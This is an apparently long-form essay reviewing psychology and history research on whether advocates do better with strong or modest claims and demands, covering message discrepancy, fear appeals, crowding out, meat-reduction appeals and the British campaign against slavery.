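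If people move a quarter of the way toward a claim, a claim 8 points away moves them 2 points and a claim 48 points away moves them 12. Persuasion keeps increasing with distance, so an advocate with such an audience would never have a reason to soften her message. She wouldn't need to worry about her reputation either. Cohen found that participants' opinions of a speaker changed according to how warmly he described another person, regardless of whether they agreed with the description.

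This result is not a safe guide to cases outside the drama club. The participants had just formed their opinions of fictional people and had no reason to defend those opinions. Cohen notes that low personal involvement could explain the results. Someone who has voted against environmental regulation for years has more reason to defend their position.

In 1957, Hovland, Harvey and Sherif studied opinions on a subject people cared about, the prohibition of alcohol in dry states. They found that the further a speaker's position was from a listener's own, the less the listener's opinion changed. Listeners who were far from the speaker's position also remembered it as more extreme than it had been, while those who were close to it remembered it as even closer to their own. On this account, a listener finds a range of positions acceptable and rejects whatever falls outside it.

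Choo raises two doubts about the study. People with strong views on prohibition may differ from moderates in other ways that make them harder to persuade, whatever the message. People can also easily call an anonymous speaker biased. Both points are fair, and they leave open what a trusted speaker could have achieved on the same subject. That question matters for most political causes, where people have firm views on the issue and at least some of them respect the advocate.

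### Do people mishear an extreme claim or discount it?

A listener may resist an extreme claim because she thinks it is more extreme than it is, or because she understands it but gives it little weight. A clearer explanation can help only in the first case.

Huang, Fink and Cai (2021), in *Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change*, compared four models that answer this question differently, in an experiment with 448 people. The best supported was a model from 1983 in which people discount the message. In that model, a listener's new belief is a weighted average of her old belief and the speaker's claim:

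new belief = (w₀s₀ + wΔs) / (w₀ + wΔ)

The listener's old belief is s₀, with weight w₀. The claim is s, with weight w, which is larger for a more credible speaker. The discount Δ equals e^(−γψ), where ψ (psi) is how discrepant the claim feels to the listener and γ (gamma) sets how fast Δ falls as ψ rises. When ψ is 0, Δ is 1 and the claim gets its full weight. As ψ rises, Δ shrinks towards zero.

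Suppose that the listener who believes in eight hours of sleep would count a claim at full weight as much as her own belief, and that each hour of discrepancy reduces the claim's weight by 40%. A speaker who recommends six hours then moves her by 0.53 hours, and one who recommends four moves her by only 0.46. If the speaker has ten times the weight, he moves her by 1.6 hours when he recommends six, 2.3 when he recommends four, and 1.2 when he recommends none. Credibility makes every message more effective and shifts the peak towards stronger claims, but claims beyond that peak still persuade less.

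The evidence for the discount is weaker than the algebra might suggest. Fink and his colleagues fitted the model in 1983 and estimated γ at 0.004 (standard error 0.003) for people who saw a single message, which is compatible with no discount at all. For people who saw two messages, they estimated it at 0.015 (standard error 0.004), which is much clearer evidence of a discount.

Theorists have not settled the question. In earlier models, belief change generally rises and then falls as a message moves further from the listener's own view. *Mathematical models of message discrepancy* (2022) proposes a model in which belief change keeps rising, unless an extremely discrepant message changes other factors that help to persuade people. One such factor may well be the speaker's credibility. If so, how extreme a claim is matters less to an advocate than whether making it will lose her the listener's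 trust.

How far a claim seems from the listener's own position also depends on what other positions the listener has heard. Huang and her co-authors use a version of the model in which ψ is the discrepancy divided by the range of positions the listener has in mind. A claim that the risk of extinction from AI is 20% will seem more outlandish to someone who has only considered risks between 0% and 5% than to someone who knows that serious people have said 90%.

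The order of messages can therefore matter. In the 1983 experiment, people changed their beliefs more when they saw an extreme message before a moderate one than when the order was reversed. Choo also describes a study by Weiss in which people who first saw an extreme statement judged the next speaker to be less extreme. An advocate might therefore mention a more alarming estimate before giving her own, but she would have to make clear whose estimate it was.

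### Claims that listeners don't expect

A claim can differ from what the listener already believes, which is the discrepancy, and from what the listener expects the speaker to say, which Nemecek calls disconfirmation. If the legislator, who puts the risk of extinction at 2%, expects a campaigner to say 50% and she does, the discrepancy is 48 points and the disconfirmation is zero. If he expects an AI executive to say 1% and she says 50%, the discrepancy is still 48 points, but the disconfirmation is 49 points.

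Several experiments have found that unexpected claims are more persuasive. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had a convicted mobster or a prosecutor argue for giving law enforcement either more power or less. Both men were more persuasive, and seemed more credible, when they argued against their own interests. The mobster who wanted stronger law enforcement was slightly more persuasive than the prosecutor who also did, but the difference was not significant. In another experiment, participants read a mayoral candidate's speech to influential citizens about a company's waste disposal. The same speech was more persuasive when the candidate's background or audience had led participants to expect the opposite position.

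This raises a problem for the discrepancy experiments. When Bochner and Insko lowered the recommended hours of sleep, they made the message both more discrepant and more surprising, so surprise might have caused everything they attributed to discrepancy. To test this, Nemecek first asked 36 students at a small college with compulsory chapel what policies they would expect various people to favour, from the dean of students to a known opponent of organised religion. He used their answers to choose speakers and messages that varied either discrepancy or surprise while keeping the other nearly constant. In the main experiment, with 183 students, discrepancy still had an effect, though he had expected that effect to disappear. Discrepancy therefore seems to matter in its own right.

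The results on surprise suggest that advocates should consider who makes the stronger claim as well as how strong to make it. A warning about climate change goes against an oil executive's interests more than a campaigner's, and listeners are likely to notice. But in one study, very unexpected statements about Watergate were somewhat less persuasive. The researchers suggested that readers had begun to doubt whether the speaker had really said them.

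### Frightening messages

In the sleep experiments, the stronger claim was stranger than the weaker one but not frightening. Advocates who warn of a catastrophe have to deal with both strangeness and fear, and psychologists have argued about how fear affects persuasion since the 1950s. Janis and Feshbach (1953) found that a highly frightening message persuaded people less than a milder one. Later experiments by Howard Leventhal and his colleagues generally found the opposite.

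Sigall and Helmreich, in *Opinion Change as a Function of Stress and Communicator Credibility*, predicted and found that a speaker's credibility affected opinion change when people were under low stress but made no significant difference under high stress. If this holds more widely, frightened people pay less attention to who is speaking, which would weaken experts' advantage in making extreme claims. However, this was a single laboratory experiment, and someone reading about rising sea levels at home is not under much stress.

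In 1992, the psychologist Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain the mixed results. In this model, listeners first judge the threat, meaning how severe the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they can carry it out. When they are confident of both, they try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. Otherwise, they try to control their fear, and may avoid the subject, deny the danger or resent the person who brought it up.

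By this account, how frightening a message should be depends on what it tells people to do, because a severe warning can work when it comes with a good remedy but fail otherwise. This is a particular problem for advocates who make very strong claims, because one person usually can't carry out a remedy that matches an extreme danger. For example, a smoker can quit, but no individual can stop a country from burning coal.

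Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested much of this in *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis of 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. Each study compared a frightening message with a less frightening one or with no message. On average, the frightening message improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, which is a modest effect. A typical person who got the frightening message ended up ahead of about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

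Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages worked better when they described a severe danger to which the listener was susceptible, and also when they included statements about efficacy. Both findings agree with Witte. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. Leaving out the efficacy statements made a message less effective but not harmful, whereas Witte's model would lead one to expect a worse result.

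This is probably the best evidence that frightening claims don't generally put people off. It is less useful for predicting how people respond to campaigns about collective dangers, since much of the research on fear concerns personal health, where people can protect themselves. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear worked better for one-time actions than for repeated ones. Most political work, unlike signing a petition, has to be repeated.

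### Gloomy messages about climate change

Climate campaigners often hear that dire warnings make people stop paying attention. The experiment most often cited for this view is *Apocalypse Soon?*, by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011). They proposed that many people believe the world is basically just, and that a catastrophe that harms innocent children contradicts this belief. Someone who can't accept both may stop believing in global warming.

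In Feinberg and Willer's first study, 97 students read an article about climate science. The factual part was the same for everyone, but one version ended with devastating consequences and the other with possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after reading the dire version. In the second study, 45 people unscrambled sentences, which for some of them suggested that the world is just, and then watched a dire video. Those whose sentences had suggested a just world were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their carbon footprints.

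These samples are small, and the harm appeared only among people with a particular belief. The first study also compared a message about consequences with a message about solutions. The dire version may have failed because it was too alarming, or because it gave readers nothing to do about the problem. Witte would expect denial in the second case. The study did not test a message that describes the worst and then offers a remedy.

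Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Optimistic vs. pessimistic endings in climate change appeals*, Morris, Chrysochou and colleagues (2020) gave climate stories different endings and found that pessimistic ones made people see the risk as greater. The researchers attributed this to stronger emotional arousal. The two papers give no reason to think that a pessimistic message reliably increases scepticism, though it may do so in some people.

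The largest test covered 63 countries and 59,440 people. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned participants to one of 11 interventions or a control group. One intervention presented the effects of climate change in a deliberately gloomy style. Others had participants write a letter to a member of a future generation, or tried to make climate change feel closer to home. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task. The task was to search screens full of numbers, and the more screens participants completed, the more trees the researchers paid to have planted.

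The gloomy message increased sharing by about 12%, more than any other intervention. Other interventions were best at strengthening belief and support for policy, but even those raised them by only 2% to 3%. Most participants already believed in climate change, which left little room for improvement. None of the 11 interventions got people to complete more of the tree-planting task, and several made them do less.

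Sharing helps advocates by extending a message's reach. If sharing brings the stronger claim 12% more readers, it also brings 12% more supporters at no extra cost, provided the new readers respond like the original ones. Friends of people who share gloomy climate news may already be worried, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

The tree-planting result is more discouraging, but it applies equally to the hopeful and neutral interventions, so it isn't evidence against gloomy messages in particular. It also measures an unusual kind of action. Searching for numbers on a screen takes patience and involves no company, no opponent and no prospect of changing a law. A person frightened into attending a town meeting might well quit this task after the second page of numbers.

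## Does a small demand lead to a larger one or replace it?

Searching screens of numbers to get trees planted is a single act, but a campaign usually has to make several requests in turn. How people respond to one may change how they respond to the next. Suppose the legislator funds the DNA checks, and a year later the researcher asks him to restrict the companies that are trying to build superintelligence.

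Her earlier success may help her win a larger demand because it built commitment and capacity. The legislator has taken a public position on the dangers of AI, his staff know something about the subject, and the groups that lobbied for the checks have a victory to show their donors. But the success may also hurt her, because the legislator and the voters who wrote to him may feel that they have already dealt with AI. Public pressure over nuclear weapons faded in much the same way after the partial test ban of 1963. This effect is called crowding out, where a small step lowers support for a larger one because people think the problem is under control.

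### Asking for something small first

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) produced the best-known evidence that agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. They asked householders in California to display a small sign about safe driving, and almost everyone agreed. About two weeks later, a different person asked the same householders to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. In this group 76% agreed, compared with 17% of people who heard only the second request. Psychologists call making a small request first the foot-in-the-door technique.

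Nearly half of householders accepted the large sign about driving even when the first favour was to sign an unrelated petition about keeping California beautiful. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small request start to see themselves as people who help good causes.

Advocates shouldn't expect results like these. When Arthur Beaman and his colleagues combined the available experiments in 1983, they found that the average effect was weak and nearly half the studies showed no effect or one in the wrong direction. Macmillan's *Effects of Others’ Requests*, a textbook chapter, describes the technique as especially effective for political causes and charities, where signing a petition may strengthen someone's sense that she supports the cause. According to Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology*, the technique fails when the same person makes both requests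 or when people are rewarded for complying. The failure with rewards fits Freedman and Fraser's explanation, since someone who signs for money needn't conclude that she cares about the cause.

It is less clear whether acting changes what people believe. Psychologists have long tested a related idea by having people write essays against their own views and checking whether those views shift to match. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* casts doubt on whether such experiments are robust evidence for dissonance theory. The foot-in-the-door technique could still work for other reasons, such as trust in whoever is asking.

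For *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008), the sociologist Ziad Munson interviewed people in four American cities about how they came to campaign against abortion. He found that many had joined the movement before they held firm beliefs on the subject, and some supported legal abortion when they joined. Typically, a friend or fellow churchgoer had invited them to an event at a time when their lives were changing, such as after a move to a new city. They came to share the movement's beliefs by taking part in it.

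In the example of the million listeners, people accept a claim before they act on it. Many of Munson's activists acted first and accepted the claim later. Their memories may be unreliable, and interviews with activists don't show how many other people went to one event and never came back. Still, a campaign that invites people only once they are convinced may lose some of its best recruits.

The movement asked newcomers for little effort but kept telling them that abortion kills a child, so Munson's findings don't show that a weaker claim attracts more newcomers. An advocate who warns about AI could likewise state her full view and ask people only to come to a meeting.

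### Asking for something large first

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues (1975) tried the opposite order, known as the door-in-the-face technique. They asked university students to spend two hours a week, for at least two years, as unpaid counsellors to young offenders. After everyone refused, the researchers asked the same students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 50% agreed. Among students asked only about the zoo trip, 17% agreed.

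When Cialdini and his colleagues described both requests and let students choose either, 25% agreed to the zoo trip. So just hearing about the larger request doesn't explain most of the effect. The researchers thought that students saw the smaller request as a concession and felt they should make one in return.

Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment more than four decades later in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*. They report in SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time* that their assistants asked 410 people on the University of Cologne campus the same questions and got an almost identical pattern of answers. Further analyses supported the explanation based on concessions.

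An advocate who would settle for a small demand may therefore do better to open with a large one. The researcher could ask the legislator to forbid superintelligence and, after he refuses, ask for something he can manage. But according to Simply Psychology, the technique fails if the two requests come from different people or concern unrelated causes. The legislator might see DNA checks as a change of subject. An annual safety report would look more like a concession, though it might achieve less.

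The experiments also ended with the zoo trip, so they didn't measure whether students who agreed to it were later more willing to become counsellors or felt that they had done their share.

### Offering a cheap alternative

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) ran six experiments on whether a cheap policy reduces support for an expensive one. The expensive policy was usually a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The cheap one was a green-energy nudge, which steers people's choices without restricting them. Electricity companies would put customers on renewable energy plans unless they opted out.

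In several of the experiments, participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could pass the tax or do nothing, while others could pass the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Many in the second group gave up the tax for the nudge, even though they could have passed both. The table gives the share who supported the tax, with or without the nudge.

| Comparison | Tax alone | Tax with a nudge available |
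|---|---|---|
| Tax with no emphasis on its costs, green-energy nudge | 70% | 55% |
| Tax with its costs emphasised, green-energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Tax with its costs emphasised, retirement-savings nudge | 44% | 44% |

The last row shows that a nudge that enrolled workers in pension plans had no effect on support for the carbon tax, presumably because it did nothing about carbon. So people weren't simply reluctant to pass two policies at once. The tax also didn't reduce support for the nudge, which means people gave up the painful policy for the painless one but not the reverse.

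Asking about the nudge first also reduced support for the tax among people with policy expertise. Of 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy, 76% supported the tax when asked about it first, and 59% when asked about the nudge first. The effect was weaker in another experiment. With the nudge, support fell from 72% to 63% when the description of the tax played down its costs, and from 46% to 38% when it stressed them, but neither drop was statistically significant.

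Participants generally thought the nudge would work at least as well as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, Hagmann and his co-authors tried correcting this belief. Support for the tax was 70% when participants considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. It rose to 72% when the researchers added that the nudge would have only a small effect, and to 73% when they pointed out that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Support for the nudge hardly changed in either case.

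The decisions in these experiments were hypothetical, but Seth Werfel studied people in Japan who had actually taken steps to save energy. The government had urged households to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. For *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Werfel surveyed Japanese adults about a tax increase on carbon emissions. He first asked some of them to tick off the energy-saving steps they had taken. The other respondents either read about the energy-saving campaign without getting a checklist or read nothing about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*.

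People who filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax. They also gave more weight to individual action compared with government action, and thought energy and the environment mattered less as national priorities. So the checklist seems to have made the issue less important to people as well as reducing support for one policy, which is worse for campaigners who need the public to keep paying attention.

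Werfel assigned the checklist at random, so the respondents' politics can't easily explain the result. But he changed only whether people thought about their past efforts, so he measured the effect of remembering a small step rather than taking one. Kubota (2017), in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*, reports that a checklist with only one very easy action had no effect on support. However, people who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, even though this is an opinion, not an achievement. Werfel warned against applying his findings to people who spend their lives on environmental causes.

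Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar result from New Zealand. In a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties, those who first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home were less supportive of climate policy for agriculture. The information was less likely to reduce support for policies to protect biodiversity, which again suggests that a small step mainly competes with larger steps on the same problem.

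The most recent evidence suggests that small demands do not crowd out larger ones. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people in Iran, 308 students in Australia and about 625 members of the Australian public to rate the effectiveness of climate measures. Some rated mostly or only lifestyle changes, while others rated mostly or only government policies. The mix did not significantly affect people's support for government action or how far they held the government responsible.

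Ghasemi and colleagues also list earlier studies that found no crowding out. In one, people who had eaten less red meat for environmental reasons were as likely as others to donate to an environmental organisation, and said they had become more concerned about the climate.

These null results are compatible with the earlier findings because the studies tested different situations. Participants in Iran and Australia read about lifestyle changes in the abstract, whereas Hagmann's participants saw a cheap policy that could substitute for an expensive one, and Werfel's had a list of things they had already done. Crowding out probably happens only under some conditions, which makes it hard to predict in a real campaign.

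### Eat less meat, or none?

Animal advocates have tested small demands against large ones more directly than most movements have. They can ask people to eat less meat or to give it up, and support either request with the same claims about animals, health and the environment.

Many more people accept the smaller request. In Faunalytics' *"Reduce" Or "Go Veg"?*, participants watched a video about people who were eating less meat or about people who had stopped eating it, and could then pledge to do the same. Cameron, Wilks and Jaeger (2023), in *Reduce by How Much*, report that 59.4% pledged to cut back and 15.4% pledged to stop. If everyone kept their promises, the smaller pledge would reduce meat consumption more, provided that the people who made it cut back by more than 26% on average. But the two groups were equally likely to use a restaurant voucher for a meatless meal, so the pledges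 may not be a good guide to what people actually eat.

A request to "cut back" on meat doesn't specify an amount. Cameron and colleagues asked 205 Dutch students, who ate meat at an average of 8.2 meals a week, whether they would reduce that by 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% for one week. Almost all (96%) would accept a 10% cut, but this would save only 0.8 meat meals per student. About 34% would give up meat entirely, which would save 2.4 meals per student across the whole group. Asking for a 70% cut would save the most, at 3.1 meals per student.

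Heavy meat eaters were less willing to cut down. If willingness had nothing to do with how much meat people ate, the request to give up meat would have cut 2.8 meat meals per student instead of 2.4. People with the least to give up are therefore the most likely to accept a demanding request. Advocates in other fields may face the same problem if, for example, the companies most willing to accept strict safety rules are already the most careful.

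In a second study, with 500 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, medium-sized requests again did best. However, participants only said what they would do, and only for a single week. Such statements may not predict behavior. The film tested in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* changed people's intentions a great deal but didn't change what they ate.

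*Cut back or give it up* (Sparkman, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) followed people for longer. Faunalytics' *Meeting Meat Eaters Halfway* summarises its two experiments. In one, 1,650 Americans from an online work platform read a one-page article that encouraged them to eat less meat, to stop eating it, or to walk more. Five months later, those encouraged to eat less still reported eating 7% to 9% less meat. Those encouraged to stop reported eating 2% to 4% less, which was not statistically significant. Both appeals had lasting effects on beliefs about meat, but only the appeal to eat less had a lasting effect on intentions.

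In an interview for Future Feed's *New Study Finds 'Eat Less Meat' More Persuasive Than Veganism*, one of the researchers said they were "a little bit surprised" that a page of text had worked. In the other experiment, which used a larger and nationally representative sample, neither appeal changed meat consumption, even in the short run, and the increase in people's intentions to cut back had vanished after two months. The articles did seem to affect liberals and people with at least a two-year degree. The first sample was younger, more liberal and more educated than the country as a whole, and when the researchers picked out similar people from the second sample, they got results consistent with the first.

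The evidence that the smaller request works better is also weaker than it looks. *The effects of “reduce” and “eliminate” appeals on individual meat consumption* (Macdonald, Caldwell and Boese, 2016) found a statistically significant effect for only one of the two appeals, but the reductions after five weeks, 7.1% and 5.8%, were too close to show that the effects differed. Maya Mathur and her colleagues reviewed meat-reduction studies in 2021 and came to the opposite conclusion, that forceful messages such as "go vegan" worked better than modest ones. Those studies differed in many ways besides the size of the request, so the comparison is rough.

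None of this shows whether people who cut back go on to give up meat. The 7% to 9% reduction in Sparkman's first experiment lasted for five months, which suggests that people didn't become complacent, but it is far short of vegetarianism. Asking people to give up meat may have an advantage here because it affects how they see themselves. Cameron and colleagues cite research showing that vegetarians identify with their diet more strongly than people who eat less meat, and that people are more likely to stick to a diet that is part of their moral identity. Even so, as many as 84% of people who become vegetarian later go back to eating meat.

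### Bigger cages or no cages

Animal advocates also disagree about what to demand of governments and companies. Gary Francione, a law professor, argued in *Rain Without Thunder* (1996) that the movement should stop campaigning for better treatment of farm animals and work to abolish their use altogether. Animals are legally property, and he argued that when their interests conflict with their owners', the owners nearly always win, so the reforms that pass are mostly those that cost the industry little. He also thought that reforms make the public more comfortable about eating animals. He wants advocates to present veganism as the least that morality requires.

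Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* helped start the modern movement, and the campaigner Bruce Friedrich took the other side in a 2006 article. They argued that reforms reduce animal suffering now and also bring liberation closer, because a society that starts to take animals' interests seriously will find it harder to stop.

Francione criticizes reforms on two grounds. He argues that a reform may be inadequate, since a hen in a larger cage is still in a cage, and most reformers would agree. He also thinks reform is counterproductive, which is a prediction about how the public will react. If that prediction is wrong, reforms can still be worth having even if they are inadequate.

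California provides some evidence against the prediction. In 2008, about 63% of voters approved Proposition 2, which required farms to give hens, pigs and calves enough room to turn around. Ten years later, about 63% approved Proposition 12, which required cage-free housing for hens and banned the sale in California of eggs from caged hens, including those kept in other states. Voters evidently didn't think the first law was enough. But Proposition 12 was itself a welfare reform, and people could vote for it without giving up eggs.

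Switzerland's experience gives reformers less support. The country got rid of conventional battery cages in the early 1990s, long before most others, but in a 2022 national vote about 63% of voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming. The government had opposed the proposal partly on the grounds that Swiss animal welfare law was already among the strictest in the world. Francione would expect a country with good welfare laws to make this argument. Nobody knows how many votes it changed, and opponents also warned of higher food prices.

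The agricultural economists Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk found in 2011 that American demand for pork and poultry fell slightly as media coverage of animal welfare increased, and that shoppers moved their spending to other food rather than to other meat. This counts against the idea that, in the short term, reform campaigns make people feel better about eating meat. However, the coverage included exposés of cruelty as well as news of reforms, and Francione would expect the news of reforms, not the exposés, to reassure people.

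### When does a small step replace a larger one?

Freedman and Fraser's householders and Werfel's respondents had all done something small for a good cause, yet they reacted in opposite ways. An experiment published in 2006 by Ayelet Fishbach, Ravi Dhar and Ying Zhang may explain why. In it, people who had succeeded at one step toward a goal lost interest in other steps if they thought about that success, but became more interested if they thought about their commitment to the overall goal.

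A small sign in a window does almost nothing for road safety, so the householder can't easily feel that she has solved the problem, but she can conclude that she cares about it. A long checklist of energy-saving measures, however, can lead people to think they have done enough. This difference would also explain why Werfel found no effect when his checklist contained only one easy action.

Gregg Sparkman, who led the meat study, tested the idea with Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber in *Moderating spillover*. According to Ghasemi and colleagues, recalling past environmental actions at first reduced support for a carbon tax, but this effect disappeared and even reversed when people considered how those actions reflected their values. Sparkman's team concluded that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy, and does so only when individuals rather than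 industry would bear the cost. Hagmann's results fit this, since support for the tax recovered when participants learned that the revenue could lower their other taxes.

How an advocate describes the small step therefore matters. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends describing such actions as steps toward the higher goal of limiting climate change. Hagmann's last experiment suggests also saying plainly how little the step achieves. Learning that the nudge would do little did not significantly reduce support for it, which was 79% among people who learned this and 82% among those who didn't. The researcher could tell the legislator that DNA checks are worth funding but won't protect anyone from superintelligence.

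The evidence for these conditions is moderately good at explaining how people answer surveys, but it is a weak guide to politics. A participant in an online experiment judges both policies within five minutes, while years may pass between a small law and a larger one. By then, voters may have forgotten the small law, and its supporters may have built an organisation that can campaign for the next, but surveys of individuals would not capture either effect.

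An advocate who can't predict how people will react to a small victory can still work out how much complacency would make it a mistake. In the earlier example, the small demand would cut the risk by 5% and the large one by 40%. Suppose she can have the small one now, and that the effects of the two add up. Accepting it is a mistake only if doing so lowers her chance of winning the large one by more than 12.5 percentage points, because 12.5% of 40 is 5. But the large demand had only a 5% chance to begin with, so even if the small victory eliminated that chance, she would lose 2 points of expected risk reduction and gain 5.

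Complacency is a greater danger to campaigns close to winning. If a small victory cut the large demand's chance of success from 50% to 30%, she would give up 8 points to gain 5.

This danger is also greater when the small demand achieves very little. An annual safety report that cut the risk by 0.5% would do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of winning the large demand by more than 1.25 percentage points. People who agree about how the public will react can therefore disagree about whether to accept a reform. Francione thinks welfare laws do very little for animals, so on his view even mild complacency would make them harmful. Someone who thinks getting a hen out of a cage spares her a great deal of suffering could accept a reform that caused much more complacency.

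## What happened when movements chose one or the other?

Francione and Singer's disagreement over whether to reform a practice or abolish it is at least as old as the campaign against British slavery. In 1787, twelve men in London had to decide whether to attack slavery itself or only the trade that supplied it. The results of their choice took half a century to emerge, which is longer than any survey experiment runs.

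### The slave trade, 1787 to 1807

The twelve committee members, most of them Quakers, agreed that slavery and the slave trade were both evils, but they feared that if they attacked both they would lose everything, so they chose to attack only the trade. Parliament plainly had the power to regulate commerce, while the colonies had their own legislatures and might claim that slavery was their business. The navy and the customs service could enforce a ban at sea, but nobody could enforce a law in the middle of a Caribbean island. The committee could also tell planters that it did not intend to take their property. Granville Sharp, who became its chairman, wanted to include slavery, but the others overruled him.

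The committee didn't think it was giving up much. A planter who couldn't buy more people would have to keep the ones he had alive, which meant feeding them better, punishing them less and sparing pregnant women. The committee expected each improvement to bring enslaved people closer to freedom.

The committee's demand was modest, but the abuses it documented were severe. Thomas Clarkson, who gathered its evidence, went to Bristol and collected accounts of massacre and torture. He found from one ship's crew list that 32 sailors had died on its last voyage, and witnesses told him that the ship's captain had poured hot pitch on another sailor's back.

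The House of Commons still rejected a ban on the slave trade in 1791, by 163 votes to 88. A year later, after more than 500 petitions had arrived, the abolitionists' leader in Parliament, William Wilberforce, tried again. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, moved to insert the word "gradually", so that the motion read that the trade "ought gradually to be abolished". The House accepted the amendment by 193 to 125 and passed the amended motion by 230 to 85.

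If the 125 were the members who wanted an immediate ban, they made up only 39% of those voting, so adding the word "gradually" probably turned a defeat into a large majority. But that majority passed a resolution, not a law, and the resolution set no date. Two days later, the abolition committee declared that gradual abolition was not an adequate remedy. Dundas then proposed to end the British trade on 1 January 1800. The Commons brought the date forward to 1796, but the House of Lords let the measure die, and the trade remained legal until 1807.

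Historians disagree about whether Dundas caused the delay, and the argument has become public because Edinburgh approved a plaque that blames him for the enslavement of more than half a million people. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls him a "great delayer". Mullen counts more than 2,000 British voyages from 1793 onward, which carried over 583,000 Africans across the Atlantic. He finds that the amendment surprised the planters' lobby, and that Jamaica's agent in London first reported it as unwelcome news. Within days, however, a merchant on one of the lobby's committees wrote that he was glad negotiations with Dundas had begun. Dundas also wanted the colonial legislatures to cooperate, and Mullen argues that the planters who dominated them would never have cooperated.

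McCarthy (2022), in *Bad History*, replies that Dundas was one obstacle among many. The House of Lords and George III were hostile to abolition, Britain was at war with France from 1793, and a revolt by enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had alarmed Parliament. She also cites the historian Dale Porter, who thought the 1800 date did not depend on the planters' cooperation.

The two also disagree about a vote in 1796, when a bill for abolition failed in the Commons by 74 to 70. Mullen blames Scottish members who took their lead from Dundas. McCarthy points out that only 12 Scottish members voted against the bill, while 31 did not vote. The bill would have passed if five of those 12 had abstained, or if five more supporters had turned up, and 93 members had backed it at an earlier stage. Even then it would still have had to pass the Lords, so McCarthy is more convincing about what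 could have become law in the 1790s. Mullen's evidence is stronger for the claim that opponents of a reform can come to welcome a promise to carry it out later.

A weaker claim did better in 1806. The lawyer James Stephen drafted a bill to stop British traders supplying enslaved people to the colonies of France and its allies. Its backers presented it as a way to hurt the enemy and said little about humanity. Parliament passed the bill, which ended a large part of the British slave trade. This partial ban led to a full one the following year, although a new government that favoured abolition had also come to power.

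### "Immediate, not gradual"

Baker (2024) reports in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* that 700,000 people were still enslaved in the British West Indies when the ban on the slave trade came into force. *Those who wish to see the Slave System decline*, a history of abolitionism at Cambridge, reports that smugglers at first carried on despite the fines, and Parliament passed a Slave Trade Felony Act in 1811. By 1823, abolitionists had realised that the lives of enslaved people were not improving as they had expected. The founding committee had correctly judged that it could win the smaller demand, but the larger one did not follow by itself as it had assumed.

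The Society for Mitigating and Gradually Abolishing the State of Slavery described slavery, in the prospectus in its *Substance of the Debate on Slavery*, as inflicting almost every injury that law exists to prevent. Yet as its name shows, the society made another modest demand, for gradual abolition. Its leader in the Commons, Thomas Fowell Buxton, said in May 1823 that he hoped to start a process that would end slavery, "though not speedily".

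In her 1824 pamphlet *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*, Elizabeth Heyrick attacked this policy from outside Parliament. She thought people who got used to the idea of gradual emancipation would slowly become indifferent to emancipation itself, and that if they could accept slavery for one more year, they could accept it indefinitely. She argued that strong feeling produces great effort but doesn't last, so an opponent who wins a delay has probably won the argument.

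Heyrick also asked her readers to stop buying West Indian sugar, and compared those who bought it to receivers of stolen goods. She claimed that slavery would end if a tenth of the population gave up the sugar, but did not explain where the figure came from. She suspected slaveholders of inventing gradual emancipation as a trick. Mullen's evidence on the slave trade in 1792 suggests otherwise, since the planters' lobby exploited a delay that it had not planned.

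The preface to an 1837 American edition credits Heyrick's pamphlet with converting Britain's leading abolitionists to immediate emancipation. But the publisher was an antislavery society that wanted to persuade Americans of the same view, and the conversion was slow. According to Baker, younger abolitionists inspired by Heyrick and others formed the Agency Committee in 1831 to call for immediate emancipation. In the 1832 general election, more than 200 candidates who had pledged to support it won seats.

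Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in August 1833, but with two large concessions. Slave owners received £20 million, equal to 40% of government spending that year, while the people they had enslaved received nothing. Children under six became free, but everyone else had to work unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices" for up to six years. According to The National Archives' *1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*, apprentices could buy their release even if the employer objected, and employers could not separate families. Apprenticeship lasted until 1838.

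The demand for immediate abolition produced a law within two years, after the demand for gradual abolition had produced none in eight. The law fell short of immediate abolition, but the government made the concessions at the end, and the abolitionists had not offered them at the start.

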